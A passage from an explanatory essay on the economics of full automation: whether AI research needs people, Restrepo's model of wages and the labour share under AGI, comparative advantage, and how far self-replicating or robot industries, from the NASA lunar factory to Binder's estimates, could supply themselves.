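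New research often lacks such a signal. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This too is the company's own measurement. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A success rate that includes those tasks doesn't measure how often the agents would succeed alone.

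*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a harder test, in which agents worked on research questions from other scientists' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but those scientists rejected both results. Two cases are far too few for a general conclusion, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Still, this is the kind of failure one would expect if humans now mostly contribute judgement about which results are worth having.

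That contribution may be important even if it takes few hours. A researcher who spends ten minutes rejecting a bad line of work could save weeks of computing. Judgement is hard to measure because so little time can have such a large effect, but it would be rash to assume that AI can't learn it. Bun's reviewing agents already exercise a narrow kind of judgement, and five years earlier few people would have given that job to a machine.

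### Whole jobs

It is still unclear how many people an office needs when AI takes over many of its tasks. Furman, who knows the work of the White House Council of Economic Advisers well, judges that it would need about ten people instead of 35, but nobody has run the Council that way. He also chose the example to provoke, and many of his former colleagues disagreed with it.

His reasons are more useful than the number. He held a junior post at the Council in the 1990s and later ran it, and he thinks AI could do about 95% of the first job but could not do the second. He says the difference lies in the work, not in how clever he was at each age. As a junior he mostly analysed data and wrote memos, and the 5% that AI could not do included finding his boss a clean tie. As chair he spent much of his time in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress.

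Furman expects the same difference between organisations. The National Economic Council, another White House body, hires similar people, but its junior staff spend more of their time running meetings and building coalitions. He thinks those junior staff are safer from AI than even some senior economists at his old office.

On this view, human work again moves outward, towards dealing with other people, partly because those others are human. A president who wants advice from someone he trusts may not accept it from a machine, however good its analysis. If more people in those meetings had AI agents negotiate for them, there might be fewer meetings for people to attend. Furman's estimate holds the rest of government fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen if every office made the same change.

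Keeping only the senior jobs also creates a problem. Furman says he would not be who he is without the intensive experience and mentoring he got as a junior. If AI does the junior work, fewer people will learn enough to direct it or to notice when it is wrong. Bainbridge saw the same problem among plant operators, whose skills faded once the machine did the routine work. An organisation that automates could therefore stop producing the experienced people it needs. It would then have to pay to train people deliberately, or let the machines decide more.

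### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI research could matter far more than its size suggests, because better AI can speed up the research that produces the next improvement. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress accelerates without any increase in human effort, but if it is weak, each round of improvement helps less than the one before.

The first obstacle is the weak-link problem, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 60 spent writing code, 25 waiting for experiments to run and 15 on human decisions and review. If AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes 40 days, so research goes 2.5 times as fast. If human decisions and review still take 15 days, no improvement elsewhere can make research more than 6.7 times as fast.

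Anthropic found that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The software company that He and colleagues studied had the same problem and responded by having people review less. An AI developer could do the same, but it might then understand its own systems less well. If AI took over all the human decisions in the example, the project would still take 25 days because the experiments have to run. Computing would be the remaining bottleneck, so the loop could stall even though it no longer needed people.

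The second obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each later one requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each new generation also doubles the speed of research, the next takes nine months and the one after that just under seven. If it raises the speed by only 20%, the next takes 15 months and the one after that almost 19. The loop speeds up only when each generation multiplies the speed of research by more than the amount of research required is multiplied.

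These obstacles work together. In the example where people keep 15 days of work per project, research can double in speed twice, but a third doubling would exceed the limit of 6.7 times the original rate. A loop can therefore look explosive for two generations and then slow down. It keeps accelerating only if each generation also takes over some of the work that held back the last one.

The evidence so far covers the parts of the loop better than its overall strength. In Demirer and colleagues' data, three generations of coding tools together raised releases by 30%. If AI research sped up that little, its growing difficulty would probably outweigh the gain. But most of those developers work on ordinary software, where users' attention may be the limit, whereas an AI company can use a better training method as soon as it works. Anthropic's index does come from an AI company, but it measures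 who does the work, and AI could lead a rising share of tasks without research getting any faster.

Someone who thinks people will remain necessary can point out that even at Anthropic, which has the tools and strong reasons to use them, no kind of research work that it measured runs without a person. The record since 2024 also fits the view that automating one stage of the work leaves people as the bottleneck at the next. Someone who expects that bottleneck to disappear can reply that it keeps moving. People reviewed the code when AI wrote little of it, but within about a year AI was reviewing more pull requests than people were at one company. If this pattern continues, the argument for permanent dependence needs a final stage that machines can't take over, and none of these studies identifies one.

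Better data would help decide between them. AI companies could report how many hours of human work go into each new model, how much of the work AI leads, and how much performance improves for a given amount of computing. If human hours per model kept falling while progress held steady or sped up, the case for dependence would weaken. A more direct test would be to give AI systems the computing and the goal, take the researchers away for some months, and see whether the next model was any better. Judging by Anthropic's own ratings, Claude could not yet pass such a test for any of the 378 most detailed kinds of work on its list.

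## An economy in which machines can do all essential work

None of the evidence so far shows whether machines will ever take over the last human tasks. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo assumes that they can, and works out what would then happen to growth, wages and human work. In his model, people can go on working and earning wages, but living standards no longer depend on what they do. He wrote the paper for a conference that asked economists to take AGI as given, according to the economists Benzell and Fradkin in their podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* He discloses that he has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025.

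### The two premises

The first premise is that the economy develops AGI in Restrepo's sense, so that α, the compute needed to replicate a unit of human work, becomes finite for every kind of work. This requirement then settles at a fixed level, which may still be too high to make automation worthwhile. If an AI system needed as much compute to teach a violin lesson as to design a power station, the human teacher would keep the job.

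The premise extends to work in which customers value being served by a person. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks. A patient might prefer a human therapist to an ordinary chatbot, but Restrepo doubts that anyone would insist on one if the alternative matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. In his model, a preference for people raises α but does not make it infinite.

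It is hard to believe that machines could do work whose whole point is that a person does it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the example of athletes in *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter. But they also show that his conclusion about growth can hold even if machines can't do everything. Machines need only be able to do some set of tasks that can expand output without limit, even if the other tasks stay the same. Sport could then remain human forever without limiting growth. Restrepo's economy would therefore be easier to reach, because AI would have fewer tasks to master.

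The second premise is that compute is finite at any given time but grows without limit. Restrepo puts the world's total computing capacity at 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and about 10²¹ now, with a possible long-run total of 10⁵⁴. Estimates for one human brain range from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if total output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of that work and the value of one more unit stay below some ceiling.

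Suppose a country keeps getting richer but holds the same number of poetry readings every year. If audiences will never pay more than $1,000 for an extra reading, however rich they become, poetry readings are supplementary. If the amount they will pay keeps rising without limit, the readings are a bottleneck.

Besides food, energy and logistics, Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include scientific research, maintaining infrastructure, defence and policing. His examples of supplementary work also include crafts, literature, the work of judges and possibly academic economics. He offers these lists only as illustrations, because the boundary between the two kinds of work depends on what future people want and what alternatives they have.

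The word "bottleneck" can mislead, because in Restrepo's sense work can be a bottleneck even if machines do it easily. Fradkin, who attended the conference, recalls that people there took the word to mean a small step that a machine can't do, such as supplying a bank account number.

Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck also includes tasks that growth doesn't require. Benzell suggests that a task is a bottleneck if its elasticity of substitution with other work is one or less. At an elasticity of 2, for example, output can grow without limit even if nobody does the task. But if people do a fixed amount of it, one more unit still becomes ever more valuable as everything else expands, so the task meets Restrepo's definition. In a formula like Jones and Tonetti's, a task meets that definition at any finite elasticity.

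Work is therefore supplementary only if the economy could do without it and people stop offering more for it as they get richer. If the price of a haircut kept rising with customers' incomes, haircutting would be a bottleneck, and machines would eventually do it.

### Why machines take over every bottleneck

If machines can do everything and compute keeps growing, output can grow without limit, because even dividing compute equally among all kinds of work would expand all of them. Suppose instead that only people do some bottleneck work. The model holds the number of people fixed, so the amount of that work cannot keep growing, and by the definition of a bottleneck, the value of one more unit must rise without limit. The value of a unit of compute does not rise this way as compute becomes more plentiful. Eventually the work is worth more than the compute needed to do it, so machines start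 doing it.

For example, suppose an hour of some work is worth $100 but would take $10,000 of compute. If its value doubles every ten years, machines will be doing it by year 70, when an hour is worth $12,800. If the work is a poetry reading that will never be worth more than $1,000, machines will never do it.

Restrepo counts work as automated if machines do some of it, so people may still do bottleneck work alongside machines. Supplementary work is done by people alone only if it stays worth less than the compute needed to do it. According to Restrepo, so many people are available for this work that their wages are too low to justify using compute instead.

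This is why Restrepo thinks much of today's work "may never be automated". Fortune (2026) reported this as a claim that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo does not estimate how much work is supplementary. If no work is supplementary, machines end up doing some of every kind of work.

### From a product to a sum

Imagine an economy with two jobs, growing food and delivering it. Output is the square root of the product of the amount of growing and the amount of delivery. People can do 100 units of work in total, and one unit of compute replaces one unit of human work in any job that machines can do.

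| Jobs machines can do | Compute | Output | Output if everyone stopped working | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Growing only | 9,900 | 995 | 0 | 497 |
| Both | 9,900 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 |

When machines can only grow food, people do all the delivery, and nobody would eat if they stopped working. Once machines can also deliver food, the economy has 10,000 interchangeable units of work and puts half into each job. If all the people then stopped working, output would fall by just 1%.

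Restrepo proves a general version of this result. If all work is a bottleneck, output eventually becomes

Y = A × (machine compute + compute equivalent of human work)

where A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker's compute equivalent is the compute it would take to replicate the most demanding work that person can do. Supplementary work that only people do adds a further term, which has a ceiling.

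The proof assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all compute and all human work exactly doubles output. Thompson and colleagues doubt this because rare earth minerals might run short however much compute there is, and because people spend their money differently as they get richer, for example on more healthcare and education. If the three economists are right, output might grow more slowly than compute, and some work that seems supplementary today could become a bottleneck. But a shortage of minerals would not by itself make people necessary again, because a human worker can't replace a missing mineral either.

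### The labour share

In a competitive economy, people who work alongside machines earn the value of the compute they save. People who do only supplementary work earn less than their compute equivalent. The labour share therefore can't exceed

compute equivalent of human work ÷ (machine compute + compute equivalent of human work)

Suppose all human work is equivalent to one unit of compute, each unit produces $50 trillion a year, and everyone works alongside machines.

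| Machine compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | $100 trillion | $50 trillion | 50% |
| 9 units | $500 trillion | $50 trillion | 10% |
| 999 units | $50,000 trillion | $50 trillion | 0.1% |

Total wages are the same in every row. The labour share falls because the rest of the economy grows.

Restrepo's figures also give a rough estimate of how far away this is. If replicating a person's work takes as much computing as a brain does, eight billion people are equivalent to 80,000 to 8 million times the total computing power of today's computers, and the bound is still close to 100%. Compute would have to grow by a factor of 720,000 to 72 million to bring the bound down to 10%. That would take about 20 to 26 years if compute doubled every year, and 53 to 71 years at the average pace between 1980 and 2007. It would happen sooner if AI systems could do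 the same work with less computing than a brain, which may well be true of many jobs.

Even if the labour share tends to zero, it may stay well above zero for a long time. Benzell thinks it has a more than 90% chance of falling very far within a century of AGI, but a less than 10% chance of dropping below 1%.

### Why people would still earn wages

Human work still has value even when AGI can replicate it. Compute used to replace a worker can't be used for anything else at the same time, so a person whose work saves some compute is still worth paying.

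Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they would in a world without AI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce as much as they did before AI. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, the move would increase total output. But competitive markets in the model already maximize total output, so average wages must be at least as high as they were before AI, although some workers could earn less.

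Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo's argument compares full automation with no automation, whereas real workers would start from today's partial automation. In the imaginary food economy, wages rise from 50 to 497 while machines can do only one of the two jobs, then fall back to 50 when machines learn the other. Workers are then no worse off than before the first machine, as the argument requires, but they earn about a tenth of what they earned under partial automation.

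Restrepo's own account of the transition includes such losses. If scarce compute holds automation back, total wages rise smoothly. But if nobody yet knows how to automate a job, wages for a skill drop suddenly once machines can do the last task that requires it. Until then, people with that skill may earn a large premium because only they can do the work.

The argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in a zone without AI would need land and energy, and so would the AI economy. Suppose land earns a fifth of all income, and people and machines together do ten times as much work on the same land. Under a standard formula, wages fall by 37% and rents rise more than sixfold. Restrepo points out that wages and rents combined would still rise, as they do in this example, but a worker who owns no land would receive only the lower wage. He also expects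 AGI to expand the supply of land and energy.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) guesses that there is a one-in-three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100. People could still live well on dividends or government payments. Barnett thinks new technology could keep wages up for many years after AGI, but expects innovation to slow eventually while land and energy remain scarce. Benzell adds that investors might stop making tools for human workers if machines for AI systems earn more. Benzell still gives about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

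Technology could raise wages in Restrepo's model too. In an extension, machines also do research, and the discoveries make both people and compute more productive. How fast output grows then depends on β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, output grows by 30% a year. The same equations imply that wages in production grow by 10% a year, even though the labour share still falls towards zero. The ceiling on wages is therefore fixed only if technology does not improve.

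### Human work inside a machine economy

The *Horizon* warehouse of 1978 had no staff, but it belonged to an economy run by people. In Restrepo's economy, a business staffed by people could instead depend on machines. A bookshop might employ only people but get its electricity, deliveries, repairs and police protection from machines. The shop would need these services, but its closure would barely affect the machine-run economy. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed". Machines would account for most essential work and most income, and human work would take place within their economy.

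The effect on authority is less clear. Restrepo lists decision making among his examples of bottlenecks, so machines would end up doing at least some of it. But his model treats a decision as another unit of work and does not cover who can overrule whom. He suggests taxing the owners of compute to pay everyone an income, or treating compute as a public resource. Either policy requires a government that can impose it. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power. If that happened, workers might not even receive the value of the compute their work saves, and Restrepo's wage predictions would fail.

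*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that "humans will indeed be missed". It argues that AI systems can produce work that looks useful but damages the economy, so people must keep checking it. In Restrepo's terms, checking is one more kind of work, so his result holds if machines can do it reliably with some finite amount of compute. If they can't, his first premise is false and human checking becomes a weak link.

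The software company that handed most code review to AI saw no rise in its measures of bad code, which is weak evidence that machines can check each other.

### Comparative advantage

Economists often argue that people will still have work because of comparative advantage, the idea that even someone who is worse at everything can usefully do the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs him or her because typing would take time away from deals.

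The same could be true of AI. Suppose a given amount of compute produces $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. The AI is the better doctor, but using it as an engineer and leaving medicine to the human produces $2,200 in total. Noahpinion concludes that people could keep well-paid jobs even if machines were better at everything, but only if something limits AI without limiting people, as scarce compute does. If AI mainly competes with people for energy, people might be displaced as horses were.

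In the slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo answers with a version of the classic trade example, in which AI systems make bread and people make wine. As compute grows, the supply of bread grows but the supply of wine does not. "What good is a world with abundance of bread and no wine?" he asks. Wine becomes so valuable that it is worth using compute to make it. The theory of comparative advantage allows for this, since a large country that trades with a small one may produce both goods, and its costs then set the prices.

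In the medical example, as more compute goes into engineering, an additional engineer becomes less valuable relative to an additional doctor. Eventually compute earns the same in both jobs, and AI systems do both. The human doctor, who is a fifth as productive as the AI, then earns a fifth of what the compute earns. She still has a job, but the scarcity of doctors no longer raises her pay.

Noahpinion also claims that compute becomes more valuable as AI becomes more abundant, so human pay could keep rising. But in Restrepo's basic model, the value of each unit of compute eventually stops rising, and may fall, as the total grows, unless technology improves. Comparative advantage is therefore a good reason to expect people could find something useful to do, but it doesn't determine what they would earn. Barnett points out that both sides can gain from trade even when the worker's wage is too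 low to buy food.

### If compute does not keep growing

Machines may never have enough compute to do all essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) separates physical work from cognitive work and assumes that machines need far more compute for physical work. If total compute levels off, people may always have to do some essential physical work. The same is true if no amount of compute is enough to automate one essential physical task. In Bara's version of this second case, people who do physical work keep a constant share of income.

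Each case drops one of Restrepo's premises, so neither shows a mistake in his reasoning. If physical work needs a very large but finite amount of compute, and compute keeps growing, machines still take over that work, but later.

Bara illustrates the delay with an economy in which physical work takes 10 million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. In between, the labour share is about 50%. Bara puts it at zero by year 100, but under Restrepo's formula it is still 17% that year and does not fall to 1% until about year 115. The fall is slower because people go on earning wages after machines start doing the same work.

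The example has only about 500,000 full-time workers. With three billion, both dates would come about 44 years later. The gap between them would still be roughly 80 years, because it depends only on how much more compute physical work needs than thinking does and how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every year, the gap would shrink to 23 years. In either case, machines would do nearly all the thinking during the gap, while the economy still depended on people for physical work.

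Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, although somebody has to pay for it. They report that microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Better algorithms can compensate. Between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic progress improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But if both kinds of progress slow, AI could remain more expensive than human labor for many tasks, and companies would have little reason to build more computers. Compute might then level off with the economy only partly automated.

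Compute growth could also accelerate if it depended on the economy. Restrepo finds that machine research speeds up growth without causing an explosion, but he assumes that compute grows at a constant rate. If a fixed share of output paid for new computers instead, machine research would raise output, which would pay for more computers, which would do more research. With nothing else in short supply, growth in his model would speed up until it exploded. Whether compute growth stalls or accelerates therefore depends on the inputs needed to make more compute, including chips and electricity.

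## Whether automated industry could supply itself

AI systems need chips, electricity and metal, which people still help to produce. Human workers could become unnecessary, as in Restrepo's economy, only if machines could produce these things and the machines that make them. An industry's closure is the share of its parts, energy and instructions that it can produce itself.

### Machines that copy themselves

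After the Second World War, the mathematician John von Neumann tried to work out what a machine would need to copy itself. According to an old argument, no machine could do this, because it would need a complete description of itself. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself, and so on for ever.

Von Neumann's answer was to use the description both as instructions to follow and as text to copy. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. The machine follows the tape, picking up parts, checking that each is the right one and joining them together. When the new body is complete, the machine copies the tape into it and switches it on. Because a machine can copy a tape without interpreting it, the tape never has to describe itself. He only sketched this version informally, but he also gave a formal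 demonstration for a simpler world, a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states.

Self-copying involves no contradiction, but von Neumann's imaginary machine did not have to make its own parts. Copying becomes trivial if the supplied parts are elaborate enough. For example, a robot could "reproduce" just by putting a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. The terms "self-replicating" and "fully automated" therefore mean little unless the speaker specifies what the system gets from outside.

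### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, eighteen educators and fifteen NASA engineers met to study automation in space (Freitas, 1981, *Report On The NASA/ASEE 1980 Summer Study*). One of their teams designed a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon, where human workers would be very expensive. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the design in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*.

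A rocket would deliver a 100-tonne "seed" to the Moon, very roughly what four Apollo missions could land. Some robots would melt lunar soil into paving slabs, and others would dig up soil for the factory. One section of the factory would extract useful elements from the soil, a second would cast and cut them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into machines. Solar cells on the roof would power the factory. After a year of unpacking, the factory would be 120 metres across and make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

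If every factory then built one copy a year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, together producing 51,200 tonnes a year. The team also estimated about a million tonnes, assuming that all the existing factories work together on each new one so that it starts producing sooner.

The team described its numbers as crude estimates and the design as a proof of principle. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues later estimated in *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) that 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over about 20 years, could be enough. Their industry would start with machines that people operate remotely and that can't fully copy themselves, then work towards full closure. Neither estimate comes from a working factory.

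### The last few per cent

The NASA team divided closure into matter, energy and information. A factory must be able to make its parts, power itself and control its own work. Each kind has three tests: whether the factory can make everything it needs, make enough of it, and make it fast enough. A factory that makes every part except one bearing fails the first test, even if the bearing weighs very little.

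Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that some applications could reach 90–96% closure. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. People on Earth could send these parts and make up for missing information closure by controlling the machines remotely.

To see why the last few per cent are so hard, the team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process. For each element,

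soil needed per kilogram of output = element's share of output ÷ (its share of soil × fraction extracted)

Suppose a factory's machines are 10% aluminium and 1% copper. In the team's data, soil from the Moon's dark plains is 6.8% aluminium but contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper. The team assumed the factory could extract 93% of each. Making a kilogram of machinery would then take 1.6 kg of soil for its aluminium and about 750 kg for its copper.

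The team repeated the calculation for three mixes of materials.

| Materials in the factory's output | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of output at full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average human use of non-fuel resources | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The team's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, the factory could reach 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of output. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5–10% from Earth. If that was impossible, they recommended designing the machines around materials the Moon has plenty of, as their own factory would do by using aluminium wire. As with Grace's toaster, changing the design can remove a problem that looks very hard to solve directly. However, the 18-element list was only a first attempt and might not be enough for good computers.

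Present-day closure is also hard to interpret because firms and countries buy parts from outside whenever that is cheaper than making them. So an industry that imports half its parts may be able to make nearly all of them.

### How far partial closure goes

Suppose an industry has closure *c*, so that each unit of output requires a fraction 1 − *c* from outside. If the outside world can supply at most M, then

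output ≤ M ÷ (1 − *c*)

With 100 tonnes of outside parts a year, an industry with 90% closure can produce at most 1,000 tonnes. At 99%, the limit is 10,000 tonnes, and at 100%, outside parts set no limit.

A partly closed industry can grow as fast as a fully closed one until it reaches the limit set by its outside supply. If output starts at 100 tonnes and doubles every year, an industry with 90% closure reaches this limit after 3.3 years, and one with 99% closure after 6.6. Raising closure to 99.9% adds another 3.3 years. Once an industry reaches the limit, its output can grow only as fast as the outside supply.

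This formula is stricter than Jones and Tonetti's weak-link arithmetic, because it assumes that nothing can substitute for the outside parts. It also requires measuring closure by whatever is scarce. A 60 kg robot with 100 grams of imported chips is 99.8% closed by weight. But if the chip factory can make only enough chips for a million robots a year, that is the limit on robot production, however light the chips are.

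### Karnofsky's small loop

Karnofsky considers the gap between 99% and 100% automation the weakest point in his argument that AI could bring about explosive growth. AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for a regulator's approval. People might not trust machines with certain tasks the machines could do. Experiments can also take a long time, whoever runs them.

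Karnofsky sees a related problem with the forecasts he relies on. Surveys asked experts when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but some experts may have been imagining slightly less capable machines. If a small gap in automation matters a great deal, those machines could have much smaller effects than machines that do every task.

Karnofsky replies that most of the economy doesn't matter for this purpose, because the small loop of computers, solar panels, robots and space probes might be enough. The probes would build more computers in space, where energy and metal are abundant, and each round would provide more energy, materials and computing for the next. People could still do all the nursing and teaching without slowing the loop, and could even keep a few tasks inside it if those tasks were limited enough. Karnofsky expects detailed work on how to automate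 the loop to support his view.

This is a good answer to the objection that machines will never do everything, but it is less convincing about how small the loop is. A solar panel needs glass and purified silicon, which need furnaces, which need spare parts and the machines that make them. Under the NASA team's test, such a list is finite if each part on it adds, on average, fewer than one new kind of part. Starting from 1,000 kinds of part, an average of half a new kind leads to 2,000 in total. With an average of 0.9 the total is 10,000, and with an average of one the list never ends.

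We know the list is finite for today's economy, because people and machines together already make every machine in it. In that sense the world economy, including its people, already has full closure. Nobody has shown that it would still have closure without them. The NASA team noted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

### A robot economy that doubles every year

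Karnofsky later started a project on such questions, which led to a series of estimates by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, even with no new technology beyond AGI and the robots it controls.

He starts from US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. In his model, robots and computing replace all the workers, and the economy reinvests everything it makes. He then finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest, using a method that also goes back to von Neumann. That mix is mostly heavy industry, such as machinery, metals and construction, so Karnofsky's loop may need far more than four industries.

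Binder's more technical account, *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), allows for poorer ores and construction delays. It gives a growth rate of 0.59 a year if factories run at emergency levels. Every $100 of factories and equipment would then produce more factories and equipment at a rate of $59 a year, after replacing whatever wears out, and the economy would double in 1.2 years.

This is so much faster than today's growth because we now consume about four fifths of what we produce. Building many more factories would be pointless without more workers to staff them. If factories could also make the workers, reinvesting far more would be worthwhile. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would cover its cost in six weeks. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

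The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy makes too few machine tools and almost no suitable robots. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years, then again in two more.

He cites similar growth rates from others who assume full automation, including Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought in 2025. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, whereas automating research alone might not. If they are right, an AI company that automated all its research could raise growth less than robot factories that could copy themselves.

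But these calculations assume closure. Binder's tables estimate how fast an industry would grow if machines did every job in it, without testing whether machines can do every job. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder, and the person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum made much the same criticism: Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

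### What people still supply

Chips would probably be the hardest thing for automated industry to supply for itself. In Binder's model they make up about half the capital in an AI data centre. A comment on his technical post argues that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year might be the main bottleneck, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Another comment says the machines that print the finest patterns on chips are especially hard to multiply, and a third suggests computer memory as an existing example of such a shortage.

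Binder answers that chips are a small part of the capital a whole robot economy needs, so that economy could afford to spend much more on them. He admits that he has not looked closely and that one of his broader categories could hide a bottleneck. He may be conceding too little, because vitamin parts are small by definition. The tables show how much industry spends on a part, which is a poor guide to how hard it would be to make twice as many.

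The tables measure how much industry spends on a part, which is a poor guide to how hard it would be to make twice as many.

Robots also need vitamin parts. The scarcest, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), are precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Factories make about three million gears of one type a year, and a humanoid robot needs six, so even if humanoids got all of them, production would be limited to 500,000 robots a year. The paper estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Denain and Rivière expect the limit to rise, and think strong demand could increase the supply of gears 10 to 30 times by 2030.

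They also estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. That is one factory worker for every 80 to 250 robots made each year, not counting the people who make the components. New plants take six to nine months to build in China if the budget is unlimited, and typically two years or more elsewhere.

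Mining looks like less of an obstacle. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would need over three times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, as in the lunar factory. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would slow growth, and the economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

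All these industries also need maintenance, which is where the doubts about robots matter most. Binder thinks an AI system that can do every remote job could also operate a robot, and points out that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* describes small, carefully controlled pilot projects, but no humanoid that is capable, efficient and safe yet. Denain and Rivière also find that most humanoids now go to research or marketing because they can do little useful work.

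Binder argues that if machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the people freed from those tasks could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is the closure formula with *c* at 95%. If production doubled every year, it would reach that limit in a little over four years. Binder thinks people would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then, but nothing in his tables supports this.

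Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* provides a statistic that could show whether automated industry is getting closer to supplying itself. It follows each dollar spent on a product down the whole supply chain and measures the share that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. If a $1,000 computer led to $400 in wages at the computer maker, its suppliers and the mines behind them, the capital share would be 60%. A share of 100% would mean that machines could replicate themselves with no paid human work. In mid-2026, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, which gives no sign so far that the industry is becoming able to supply itself. The measure is imperfect, since higher profits at a chip company would raise it even if no machine replaced anybody.

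### Sunlight, ore and land

Even a fully closed industry would depend on some things outside itself. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny observed that machines, like human beings, cannot reproduce out of nothing. The NASA team therefore distinguished closure from isolation. A fully closed factory would still take in energy and raw materials, but its own machines would collect them.

A shortage of these inputs could stop its growth. The team calculated that about three billion seed factories would cover the Moon. If the number doubled every year, that would take about 33 years, including the first year of unpacking. On Earth, the limit might be land, ore or how much heat and pollution the environment can absorb.

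Automated industry would still need sunlight and ore, but both would be available even if every human worker left. People might own the land and charge for its use, but they would receive that income as owners, not for work the factory needed. Whether ownership would give them any power over the machines is a separate question.

A factory could also supply itself completely and still be under human control. The NASA team wanted people on Earth to be able to reprogram the lunar factory and change what it made. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, the factory would have been self-sufficient but not self-directed.

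## Human buyers, owners and legal responsibility

Even a factory that made all its own parts might still have a human context of another kind. Someone who accepts that machines could do all the work can argue as follows:

1. Production needs buyers, and the buyers are people.
2. Every firm has owners, and the owners are people.
3. When a firm does harm, the law holds a person responsible.
4. So even fully automated production stays inside a human context.

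None of these premises depends on production needing human workers, so the conclusion could be true even in Restrepo's economy, where nobody would miss our work. But buying, owning and being responsible are separate roles, and people might keep one while losing another.

### Customers who want a person

Some buyers care about having a person do the work as well as about the result. How long that preference lasts depends on the reason for it. A patient who prefers a human nurse because robots are clumsy may change her mind when robots improve. A reader of memoirs wants the events to have happened to the author, and better machine writing won't change that. A defendant may want a human judge because he thinks only a person should have that power over him, although people could get used to machine judges. Restrepo answers that a good enough machine would win customers over, which is more convincing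 for the nurse than for the memoir.

Suppose customers continue to prefer a person for some work, and people earn wages only for that work. The labour share then equals the fraction of total spending that goes to it. If households consume everything the economy produces and spend a fifth of their money on this work, the labour share is 20%. If half of all output goes into building more machines and households still spend a fifth of their money on this work, the labour share is 10%. The fraction could rise as everything else gets cheaper, but only if people want that much human service and can pay for it.

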